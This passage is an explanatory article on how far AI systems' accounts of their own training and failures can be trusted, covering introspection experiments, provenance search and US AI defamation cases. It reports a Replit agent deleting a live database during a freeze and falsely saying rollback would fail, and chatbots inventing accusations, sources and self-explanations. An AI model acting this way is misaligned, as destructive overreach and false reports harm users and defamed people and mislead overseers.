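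A developer could train a model to describe its own behaviour better, but the training may also change that behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, tuned models predicted their own tendency to agree far better than untuned ones. The tuning also shifted that tendency, so a developer has to measure the behaviour again after tuning before calling the description accurate.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

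Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried to test self-reports against a known internal state. His study, first published in October 2025, used a method called concept injection. A model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, in successive layers. Lindsey recorded the activations that followed a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern representing dust. He then added that pattern to the activations during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one.

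A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection and correctly identified the concept, and did so before writing the word. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one, so the successes were not lucky guesses. The injections also did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

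The result depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42 per cent of trials with an injection and 20 per cent of trials without one. But only 2 of the 50 injected trials suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable", and even successful answers contained details the model may have made up, such as an injected thought feeling "overly intense".

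Another of his experiments bears on whether a model's admission can be trusted. The researchers inserted the word "bread" as though Opus 4.1 had written it, then asked about it. The model normally called the word an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the activations that preceded the word, the model accepted it as intentional. Its account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier activations, which is evidence for a form of introspection. But the account it gave after the injection was false, because the researchers had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

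Several teams have since reproduced the basic effect in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa used light fine-tuning to raise detection as high as 95.5 per cent and correct naming of concepts to 71.2 per cent, with no false alarms. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), models denied by default that anything had been injected, even though the probabilities they assigned to possible answers showed that the injection had registered. An untrained model's denial is therefore also weak evidence.

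Singh and colleagues question what the models are detecting. They added trials in which a written instruction told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, frequently reported these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "textual manipulation" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. The models may have been responding to anything out of the ordinary. The team concludes only that the original test cannot establish that models introspect, and leaves open whether they can.

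*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) varied the position of the injection and asked the model to report that position, so that the visible text gave no clue to the answer. Its conclusion is more favourable to introspection: the model processes information about its internal state, and regulates whether to express it, before it answers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

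This dispute matters for understanding models, but settling it would not make a chatbot a reliable source on its own training. The experiments concern activity inside the model while it runs. Whether a developer licensed a newspaper archive, ignored a complaint or rewarded guessing depends on events outside the model. Even a model that detected every injection would have no information about those events unless someone had included it in the training data, the instructions or the conversation.

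### Two systems asked about their own failures

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit that writes and runs code for users. During a freeze he had intended to prevent any changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

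Some of the agent's claims had better support than others. It could base its statement that it had broken Lemkin's instructions on the conversation and the commands it had run, but it had no comparable support for its explanation that it had panicked. Its claim about the rollback concerned Replit's product, for which the company's documentation was a better source. The Stack (2025) quotes a passage stating that a rollback included "any database changes", though the passage referred to the development environment, where programmers test their work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live databases, along with better rollback. Replit's current guide, *Data recovery*, gives a recovery method for each kind of database.

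Lemkin told Fortune that, with hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account. That would be sensible for a user to do, but Replit was better placed to prevent the false claim about recovery, because it ran the backups, wrote the documentation, and could have made the agent consult both before answering.

The following month X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the platform. When users asked Grok why, its replies attributed the suspension to its statements about Gaza, technical bugs, the platform's policy on hateful conduct and answers that users had reported, according to Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025), an AFP report. Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory answers, including a denial that the suspension had happened.

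Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He was probably right that Grok didn't know, because X made the decision and nothing indicates that Grok had X's moderation records. But X gave no official explanation, which left users with Grok's guesses. A system's guesses about its own history can also be damaging claims about people. Grok told users that Musk and xAI were censoring it, and when the AI expert David Caswell asked who might have altered its instructions before an earlier incident, it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit.

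### Searching the training text

Outsiders can sometimes examine the training data directly. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes both its OLMo models and the text it trained them on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo answer with that text. For the largest model covered, the text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The comparison takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

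OLMoTrace works from an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. To look up a phrase, a program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase and repeats. About 42 steps are enough to search 4.6 trillion entries. Starting from each token of the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of words that also appears in the training text. It keeps the runs least likely to occur by chance, about 23 for an average answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the whole exchange.

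In one example, an OLMo answer included the claim that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and the user could open the document and look up the original web page. Tracing the words this way is far better than asking the model for its source, because the document exists and anyone can read it.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence that it is true. The model might have written the same sentence without a particular document, having learned the fact from thousands of others. The document might also be wrong or be about somebody else. In MacIsaac's case, a search for the words of the accusation might have found an accurate article about the other man. That error seems to have arisen at retrieval, so a log of the pages Google's system fetched would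 have been more informative.

Finding no match proves little either, because OLMoTrace finds only exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code in which the researchers had renamed variables and other identifiers. Each new name broke up the matching text. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored between 29.7 and 45.3 percentage points below a rival method on a standard measure of how highly each ranked the true source. OLMoTrace could similarly miss the sources of a false claim that a model has paraphrased or assembled from several documents.

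Other methods try to estimate how much each training document influenced an answer, but Liu and colleagues consider the best-known of them, influence functions, to require too much computation for trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace needs the complete training data, which most commercial developers keep private, so a person harmed by a false claim usually cannot run such a search, although the developer could.

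### Who can be asked for an explanation

Questions about training and known weaknesses have to go to the developer, and those about standing instructions, fetched documents and warnings received to the deployer. A user can help by saving the full conversation and its date. When one company is both developer and deployer, as xAI was with Grok, it has few grounds for referring these questions to anyone else.

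A company's statement is not necessarily better than a chatbot's. Musk's "dumb error" explained almost nothing, and a company facing a lawsuit has reasons to be selective. But people can be questioned about what they did, and their answers can be compared with records made at the time. A developer may still be unable to identify what caused a particular sentence, but it can show what it trained the model on and which errors its tests had revealed. It can also put the same question to the same version of the model many times to see how often the false claim returns.

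The developer is also responsible for how its model handles questions about itself. Users will predictably ask a chatbot where it got a claim or why it failed, and the developer knows the model usually lacks the records to answer. The developer can tune the model to abstain on such questions and direct people to published documentation or a human contact. If it lets the model guess, the self-report becomes another confident false claim, and a claimant may submit it to a court, as happened in Starbuck v. Google. Getting better evidence often depends on whether the law requires the company to disclose its records, as some EU rules do.

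## Walters v. OpenAI: a developer protected by its warnings

The American radio host Mark Walters got further than MacIsaac did. He sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT produced a false claim that he had embezzled money, and he obtained sworn testimony from a company witness. In May 2025, the court ruled against him on every ground OpenAI had raised. Other AI companies now cite the ruling to argue that warnings protect them, but it depends heavily on who read the false claim.

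### A link that ChatGPT could not open

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State over his office's investigations of it. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun-rights site AmmoLand and sat on the foundation's board, had a press release about the suit and a link to the complaint. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. Then, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he opened a new conversation and pasted only the complaint's web address.

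Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no internet connection, as its first answer warned. When he entered the address again, ChatGPT produced a description, presented as based on the document, of a suit accusing an unnamed treasurer of the foundation of embezzlement. Riehl asked once more whether it could read the link. ChatGPT falsely answered yes, contradicting its earlier warning, and named the defendant as Walters, whom Riehl had known for more than ten years. It later produced the text of a complaint in a nonexistent case, "Gottlieb v. Walters".

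Riehl had many reasons to doubt all this. A line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and OpenAI told users in its terms to check the output. He had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and he knew that Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer. The case number belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked for news coverage, ChatGPT gave its knowledge cutoff as September 2021, long before the suit. He called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation and the supposed plaintiff, who told him the story was "completely made up".

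Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error. Walters sued a month later without first asking OpenAI for a correction.

### Could a reader take the answer as fact?

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute of fact. In Georgia a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the person. Cason held that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position could have understood the output that way, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). She relied on OpenAI's general warnings, on the messages about internet access and the cutoff date, and on Riehl's admission that he knew the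 output was false.

The evidence of what Riehl believed was less one-sided than that. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quotes his testimony that the statements were "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". He also said he did not know the statements were false until he spoke to Gottlieb. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that Riehl at one point suspected ChatGPT was describing a different lawsuit from non-public files. On summary judgment, a judge must view the facts in the light most favourable to the party opposing it, so a jury might arguably have heard this evidence. But OpenAI could still have won on the separate question of what a reasonable reader would have understood.

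The contradictions in the conversation support either side. OpenAI's expert called them "red flags", according to the ABA Journal. Riehl testified that he disbelieved ChatGPT's message that it had no internet access, because its later answers convinced him that it did. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, written at New York University in support of neither party, Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) urged the court to treat warnings as only one part of the context, along with how ChatGPT had contradicted its stated limits and how OpenAI had marketed it as reliable.

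### What would careless conduct have been?

Cason also held that Walters had not shown negligence. Georgia courts compare a publisher's conduct with that of a reasonable publisher who has the normal skill of the profession. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done, or of how OpenAI fell short. OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, described its use of large training sets and human feedback to reduce hallucination, and called its efforts to avoid errors and warn users "industry-leading". He also said that no developer could feasibly check every answer before a user saw it. Walters did not rebut White's evidence on OpenAI's precautions.

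Walters' lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that publishers are not negligent merely because they know they can make mistakes. In her view, ruling otherwise would impose strict liability.

That defeats the argument Walters made, but he could have made a narrower one. Under Learned Hand's formula, a claimant can point to a single precaution whose burden is smaller than the expected harm it would prevent. ChatGPT at first correctly refused to summarise the linked page, which it could not open, so an expert could have asked why OpenAI had not trained it to keep refusing in such cases. That rule would have blocked few useful answers. Musser and colleagues proposed a similar approach, in which courts would draw on product liability to judge design choices made before release, and on agency law (the rules on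 acting through others) to judge oversight afterwards. A claimant today could also cite a study by Kalai and colleagues, published four months after the ruling, on how test scoring rewards guessing.

The comparison with the industry also has a weakness. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) that OpenAI, as the market leader, largely sets the standard it has to meet, and that smaller rivals may struggle to match it.

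### Knowing that errors happen, and knowing about this one

Walters might have lost even with evidence of negligence, because Cason classed him as at least a limited-purpose public figure, meaning someone who has joined a public debate and must prove actual malice over statements connected with it. Walters replied that nobody had been debating embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT made it up, and that a defendant should not be able to create the controversy it relies on. Cason treated the relevant debate as the wider one about gun rights, in which Walters was prominent. He said his radio programme reached 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment.

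Walters therefore needed clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the claim was false or was aware that it probably was. Nobody at the company had seen the answer before Riehl did. Walters argued that OpenAI's warnings proved it was aware, and compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not". He also objected that requiring plaintiffs to find a guilty employee would excuse any company that let a machine write without human review.

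The gossip comparison is good but incomplete, because a gossip doubts a particular story and repeats it anyway, whereas OpenAI knew only that some unknown fraction of answers would be false. That general knowledge is relevant to negligence, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI doubted what its system said about Walters. Walters could have created stronger evidence by notifying OpenAI of the false claim, but he did not. Robby Starbuck, an activist suing Google, alleges that he did notify the company. This is one reason Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to apply *Walters* at the start of that case, before either side had produced evidence about warnings or precautions.

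### No loss to compensate

Walters testified that the false claim had not harmed him. American courts can often presume harm from a false accusation of crime, but Cason held that Walters's admission rebutted the presumption. Walters could not get punitive damages either, because Georgia requires a claimant to request a correction first. He argued that a request would have been futile because Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could hardly retract a private conversation. But a request would still have alerted the company in case the claim came up again. According to Walters, OpenAI's witness would not say whether the company had done anything to prevent that.

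Any one of these grounds would have ended the suit, and a Georgia trial court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere. Goldman thought the case should never have been brought and considers its lessons limited for that reason. He also notes that if general warnings are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is little point in suing an AI company for defamation.

### Customers who believed the answer

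Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota, makes a much stronger claim. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land reports that, according to the company's complaint, former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. According to the Deccan Herald, the false statement appeared in the AI summary above the search results, and Google's search box also suggested a settlement when executives typed the company's name. The company tried to correct the problem with Google's tools, failed, and sued in March 2025.

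If Wolf River can prove this, much of the reasoning in Walters would not apply. A homeowner choosing a contractor doesn't have a court document to compare with the summary, a seat on the contractor's board or a series of contradictory answers to raise suspicion. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would appear with both true and false summaries, so the homeowner couldn't use it to decide which to doubt. The customers apparently believed the claim and acted on it. Google could still argue that a reasonable reader would have checked, but that would require people to investigate every contractor about whom Google displayed an accusation.

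Cancelled contracts would also give Wolf River the loss that Walters lacked. Unless a court finds it to be a public figure, the company needs to prove only negligence to recover for them. It would still have to say what Google should have done, and that depends on when each contract was lost. The first customers left before Wolf River knew about the summaries, so a claim for those contracts has to rest on careless design, such as the lack of a check on accusations of unlawful conduct. For contracts lost after attempts to correct the summaries failed, Wolf River can add that Google had notice. There appears to be no published ruling on Google's liability as of early December 2026, so these remain allegations.

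How a company markets its product could matter as much as the reader's circumstances. Walters argued that OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a research tool, and that users of such a tool expect facts. The court gave this argument little weight, but the case involved a chatbot with no internet access and a user who knew its limits. Many current systems search the web, link to pages and answer far more questions correctly. Readers have better reason to believe these systems, and a company that advertises the improvements will find it harder to argue that no reasonable person would believe them.

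The errors alleged in other American lawsuits arose in different ways. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a law professors' blog post, counts Sergii Grybniak's suits against Google and X as the eighth and ninth of their kind. The US securities regulator had accused him of fraud, but a court found only that he had failed to register an offering. He alleges that the companies' systems said the court had ruled that he committed fraud. In Battle v. Microsoft, the output allegedly merged two people with similar names. James Keene, a former FBI operative by his own account, is suing Google over summaries saying he was serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026, and his amended complaint of 14 October alleges that the false claims continued long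 after he had told Google about them.

### Section 230 and text that nobody posted

OpenAI's brief did not rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If someone defames you on Facebook, for example, you can sue that person but not Meta.

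Section 230 protects online companies from liability for information provided by "another" party, but many legal experts regard a chatbot's answer as the company's own speech because no outside person wrote it, GZERO Media reports. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, agrees that it does not protect AI companies, according to Reason, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. A Munich court has likewise treated an AI Overview as Google's own independent answer, PPC Land reports.

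Companies could reply that a model only remixes information that other people supplied. The Daily Journal gives two objections. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh observes that human writers also rearrange words they have encountered, yet they still count as authors. The remix argument also fails if the false claim did not exist until the chatbot produced it, as with the accusation against Walters.

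Grybniak's case is less clear-cut, because the regulator did allege fraud. But the AI system apparently added the claim that a federal court had agreed. Courts applying Section 230 often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Under that test, a company could lose its immunity because of the added claim, even if the rest of the summary was accurate. A search engine that displayed the regulator's press release unchanged would have a far better defence.

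No court seems to have settled whether the immunity covers a chatbot's false statement about a person. The law firm Crowell & Moring reviews rulings on related questions by federal trial courts in California. In Ryan v. X Corp. (2024), a court held that a site did not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. In Forrest v. Meta (2024) and Bouck v. Meta (2026), the same court found that the protection might not extend to advertisements that Meta's AI tools had enhanced or revised.

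Defendants have a reason to avoid asking courts whether Section 230 protects them. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* explains, a company that can win because nobody could reasonably have believed the output gains little by risking a ruling that Section 230 does not apply. Google's motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit did not raise the immunity either. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley proposed expressly excluding generative AI from Section 230, which would have spared claimants the argument over who counts as the output's author.

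## Starbuck v. Google: a chatbot's account of its own design used as evidence

Google argued that Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, had failed to describe any real harm, identify anyone who had read the false claims, or allege facts that would amount to actual malice. It did not rely on Section 230. On 24 July 2026 Meghan Adams, a judge of the Delaware Superior Court, rejected all three of Google's arguments. Her ruling lets the case proceed to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath.

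Starbuck got that far partly by relying on what Gemini, Google's chatbot, had written about itself. According to its answers, it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 people, and Google had deliberately built it to damage his reputation. Adams held only that she could not rule out either statement before seeing any evidence.

### From Bard to Gemini

In his complaint, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Starbuck, 2025), Starbuck says he first learned in December 2023 that Bard, Google's first public chatbot, was falsely linking him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. When he asked for sources, Bard listed articles, videos and books that did not exist. On 13 December he posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and asked for a correction. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee who had tested Bard, contacted him that day and the two exchanged emails.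 Starbuck posted again in February 2024, two weeks after Google merged Bard into Gemini. Sonnenberg then wrote that she had tried to help and had resigned.

Meta's chatbot also made false claims about Starbuck. Fortune reports that a Harley-Davidson dealership posted a screenshot of the chatbot's output in August 2024. In *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), he alleged that the system falsely described him as a participant in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court decided who was responsible. Starbuck went on to advise the company on AI bias.

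Starbuck's lawyers sent letters to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The 22 outputs he is suing over appeared between 14 August and 17 October. Most of the August ones came from Gemma, a group of smaller Google models that developers can download and run, and most of the later ones from Gemini. Nine concerned sexual misconduct, including the rape of a minor. Eight concerned other abuse, stalking, violence or a criminal record, four placed him at the Capitol riot, and one was a claim that he had lied about serving in the military. Many included invented accusers and articles, with some of the articles attributed to real journalists. Google does not claim that any of the outputs are true.

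A Google spokesperson told reporters that most of the allegations concerned Bard hallucinations that the company had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also attributed the claims to Bard. But Starbuck isn't seeking damages for any Bard output. He uses the Bard episode to argue that Google had long known of the problem.

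### Gemini's "admissions"

Starbuck alleges that on 9 September 2025, in reply to a prompt, Gemini said it had "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about him. It attributed this to "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disagreed with. It gave a figure of 2,843,917 users and said Google had not acted on its attempts to report the problem. In a later answer, it said Google had wanted to silence a critic of the company's censorship policies.

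Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe both that its AI routinely misrepresents the truth about him and that this particular answer was true. It also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the statement about bias. Adams replied that Google was in effect asking her to infer that the AI never told the truth, when the rules required her to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour.

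Google's objection is compatible with the AI sometimes telling the truth. A source that is often wrong may be right about a particular matter, but anyone relying on it needs a reason to think so, such as an independent record that agrees with it. Starbuck offered no such record. Adams's answer is easier to defend as a ruling about that stage of the case than as a view about evidence.

### Why possibility was enough

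On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a claim. In Delaware, the case continues if success is "reasonably conceivable", which the state's courts treat as close to possible. Federal courts set a higher standard, requiring a claim to be plausible, which is more than possible but less than probable. At trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, but Adams rejected Google's argument that the complaint had to meet this standard.

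Adams reasoned that the user count would be accurate only if Google's AI tracked the people it gives information to, correctly counted the falsehoods it had given them, and reported the result without improper manipulation by Starbuck. The statement about bias would be accurate only if the AI could "review and understand its own programming and design", learn from this that Google had engineered it to defame people like Starbuck, and report this correctly. She called the theory "sensational" but would not disregard it before discovery, because the AI's exact capabilities are "not yet universally understood".

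The user count mattered to the ruling because defamation requires publication, meaning that someone other than the subject received the statement. Starbuck described two people who had approached him about claims from Google's AI, but he dated these encounters only to 2025, so they may have read answers earlier than the ones he is suing over. He also alleged, without details, that his children and colleagues had received the outputs. Adams treated the figure of 2.8 million as "the necessary link" between the 22 outputs and readers other than Starbuck. Even if the figure is right, it shows only that many people received some falsehood about him. She acknowledged this gap and filled it with an inference in his favour.

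Adams also thought that Google's demand for details would be unworkable for mass publication, where a claimant would have to describe how thousands or millions of people had read a statement. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot composes a new answer for each user, whereas a newspaper prints the same article for every reader. An accusation on one user's screen is therefore weaker evidence that anyone else read the same thing.

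Delaware judges need not accept conclusory allegations without specific supporting facts, so she arguably could have rejected the self-reports on that ground and still let Starbuck proceed on the letters and the accounts of readers. Almost anyone can keep prompting a chatbot until it produces an accusation against its developer. After this ruling, a claimant in Delaware has some reason to quote such an accusation to reach discovery, which is expensive for a company even if it wins.

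Many companies could face such suits in Delaware, which Claims Journal notes is the corporate home of two-thirds of the Fortune 500. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and a federal judge applying the plausibility test might well reach a different result. Soon after the ruling, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discussed Delaware's pleading rules, which the summary of their *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes as "unusually permissive." The best argument for such rules is that claimants can't see a company's logs before discovery, so under a stricter rule a court could dismiss a case that those logs would have proved.

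### Checking the user count

Starbuck's complaint gives reason to doubt its user count. His lawyers present 2,843,917 as the total "as of the date this Complaint was filed" (22 October), but they also quote Gemini giving the same number on 9 September. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI continued to defame him during those six weeks, so a real running total should have risen. The lawyers may have attached the wrong date to an old answer. Even then, they have no evidence that Gemini was counting anything. The number's precision isn't evidence of a count either, because a model can invent seven digits as easily as two.

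The number is large but possible. Pichai said in 2025 that the Gemini app had more than 400 million monthly users, and 2.8 million would be roughly one for every 140 users. But to get this number by counting, Gemini would have needed access to records of other people's conversations, which a deployed model normally doesn't have.

According to a letter to Google from Senator Blackburn's office, other developers had put copies of Gemma into hundreds of their own applications before Google removed the model from AI Studio, its website for developers. Conversations with those copies would not ordinarily reach Google, so even Google's complete logs might miss some of the people who received a false claim.

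To check the figure, Google would have to search its stored conversations for Starbuck's name, have people judge which answers were false, and count the distinct accounts that received them. If it has deleted older conversations, nobody may ever know the true number. But Starbuck does not need the total to prove publication. A single log showing that a stranger received one of the 22 outputs would be better proof than Gemini's figure.

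### Checking the claim of engineered bias

Parts of Gemini's account are more credible than others. If the user had pointed out its made-up claims about Starbuck, the conversation itself gave Gemini a basis for saying it had fabricated things about him. Some models can also describe habits they acquired in training, but Starbuck needs to prove what people at Google knew or intended.

According to Starbuck's complaint, he asked Bard in December 2023 whether it had ever lied about him, and it answered that it had done so since October and that Google had "acknowledged the error and apologized to Starbuck". The complaint says Google had done neither. It nevertheless relies on Gemini's account of why Google acted as it did, without explaining why Gemini should have been better informed than Bard.

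An expert could test whether Gemini's answer reflected anything specific to Starbuck by putting the same questions to the same version of the model about a left-wing activist, and then about a person who doesn't exist. If every answer included a similar plot by Google's executives, that would suggest the questions were producing it. The expert could also put the original questions about Google to a rival company's model, which has no access to inside information about Google's decisions. If that model produced much the same account, Gemini's would deserve no special weight.

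Starbuck's complaint does include one comparison between people with different politics. He alleges that Bard wrote arguments for putting him to death but refused to argue that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the Democratic congresswoman, should be put to death for offending people. This is more useful than the chatbot's account of its own design because others could have repeated the test, although one comparison on a chatbot that Google has since replaced proves little. A large set of matched prompts could show whether Google's current models treat conservatives worse, but not whether anyone intended them to. Meta's AI also produced the false claim about the Capitol riot. Since both companies' systems made that error, similar training text may explain it better than a grudge at Google would.

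The table lists the records that could settle the main points.

| Point to check | Useful records | Who is likely to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| How many people received falsehoods about Starbuck | Stored conversations and the accounts that received them | Google, and other developers for copies of Gemma |
| Whether Google engineered a bias | Standing instructions, tuning examples, guidance for people who rate answers, filters, and records of changes to them | Google |
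| Whether executives wanted to discredit him | Emails, internal messages and testimony | Google and its staff |
| Whether Gemini had reported the problem | Details of any reporting tool available to the model, and its logs | Google |
| Whether the user steered Gemini's answers | The complete conversation, including earlier prompts | The user, and possibly Google |

Starbuck quotes what Gemini wrote on 9 September without the prompts that produced it. In its motion, Google asked who was "at the keyboard", whether the questions were leading, and whether the user wanted information or was engaged in "adversarial testing", according to Mind Matters' *Does It Matter WHY a Chatbot Slanders You?* (2025). That commentary describes these questions as an attempt to blame users. The criticism is partly fair when applied to the accusations against Starbuck. By his account, Gemma invented an accuser on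 21 August in response to a simple question about whether anyone had accused him of sexual assault. But the prompts are essential for assessing Gemini's statements about itself, because a chatbot may repeat a political plot that the user suggested.

At trial, Starbuck would also have to persuade the court to accept the chatbot's self-reports as proof that their contents are true. American courts generally let a party use an opponent's own statements against it, including many statements by its employees about their work. A chatbot is not an employee, and it has no first-hand knowledge of the meetings its output purports to describe. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), Volokh called the supposed admissions "red herrings" and doubted that they were evidence of the facts or the law.

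That seems right unless discovery reveals that Gemini had access to relevant internal records. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) also singles out the "sensational" theory of actual malice the case raises. The outputs accusing Starbuck of crimes don't have the same problem, because he offers them to prove that Google's system produced the accusations, not that they are true.

### What people at Google knew

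The letters give Starbuck a more conventional way to prove actual malice. Because Google is an organisation, he must ultimately show that the people there who were responsible for the publication had the necessary state of mind. At a newspaper, those people would usually include the reporter and the editor. Nobody at Google appears to have read the claims about Starbuck before users did, so the closest equivalent may be the staff who could have stopped the system from repeating them.

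Suppose one letter explained that no woman had ever accused Starbuck of assault, and Google's lawyers passed it to staff who could block the claim. If the staff accepted that the claim was false and chose to let Gemini keep making it, a jury could find actual malice. Starbuck's case would be much weaker if the letter complained only in general terms or never left the legal department.

Adams had not seen the letters, because neither side had filed them. She accepted that they might have identified the same false claims and reached people who could have acted but did nothing. She also declined to assume that Google's legal department had no responsibility for policing the outputs, since creating and managing such tools is "certainly a team effort". Google had argued that the complaint should have described the letters in more detail, but Delaware courts accept vague allegations if they give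 the other side notice of the claim.

The dates will matter once the letters are in evidence. The first five outputs appeared on 14 August, only two days after the second letter and two weeks after the first. Google could argue that it had little time to investigate, let alone change a model, but that argument is harder to make about the October outputs.

Whether Google had been warned also depends on the specific claim. An invented Rolling Stone article that Gemma cited in August was still appearing in Gemini's answers on 1 October, so a letter that mentioned it would be damaging for Google. In Starbuck's account, the claim that he had shot a man in a Nashville car park first appeared on 17 October. The letters can hardly have included a warning about that claim specifically, though they might have included a request to stop all criminal accusations against him.

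Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority that required a complaint to include such an explanation. Starbuck will probably need one at trial, because a jury may not regard Google's staff as reckless if they tried to prevent the claims and failed. He alleges that other companies' chatbots consulted public sources, identified the accusations as false and refused to repeat them. If he can prove this, Google will find it harder to argue that it could have done nothing more.

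Starbuck's posts on X are weaker evidence than the letters, since they concerned Bard and different false claims. Adams still gave them some weight because Google had merged Bard into Gemini, so the two "may share a defamatory design". She added that invented sources can support a finding of actual malice. That inference is weaker for a language model than for a reporter, because a reporter knows when he has made up an article, while a model can invent a source without any employee knowing. Bot Mutiny describes a similar allegation by James Keene, who says that Google cited Wikipedia for a life sentence that the article did not mention.

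Volokh thinks Google could be liable if it kept publishing the claims after being notified that they were false, because this might show actual malice by Google as a company. For him, this depends on the claims having reached readers they could have deceived, rather than people already investigating the errors.

### Warnings, harm and the next stage

Google argued that no reasonable reader would believe the outputs, because it warned users that answers could be inaccurate, and that these warnings counted against actual malice. OpenAI had won in Georgia with similar arguments, but only after discovery established which warnings the reader saw. Starbuck had not mentioned Google's warnings in his complaint, and Google had not filed them as exhibits.

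Google asked Judge Adams to take judicial notice of its warnings, which means accepting them as fact without the usual proof. She refused because she could not tell which warnings, if any, the people who read about Starbuck had seen. She wanted evidence of the warnings' wording and prominence at the time. That evidence may differ between outputs, since a warning in Google's own app would not necessarily appear in another company's application running Gemma.

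Starbuck alleges that Google designed its chatbot to produce falsehoods, which is another problem for Google because it cited no case on whether a warning about mistakes protects a company accused of doing so on purpose. Even if he can't prove this, Google will have to explain why a general warning to users was an adequate response to his lawyers' letters, if those letters were specific.

Adams held that Starbuck's allegations of emotional distress were enough to plead harm, even under Tennessee law. Starbuck lives in Tennessee, which does not presume damage to reputation. He alleges that the false claims have made him fear an attack on himself or his family. He is seeking more than $15 million in compensation, plus punitive damages and an order barring Google from repeating any statements the court finds defamatory.

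Google assumed for its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, and both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure, so the ruling does not decide either question. No appeal or later ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026. Unless the sides settle, Google's lawyers will have to produce the letters and answer requests for the conversation logs and training records.

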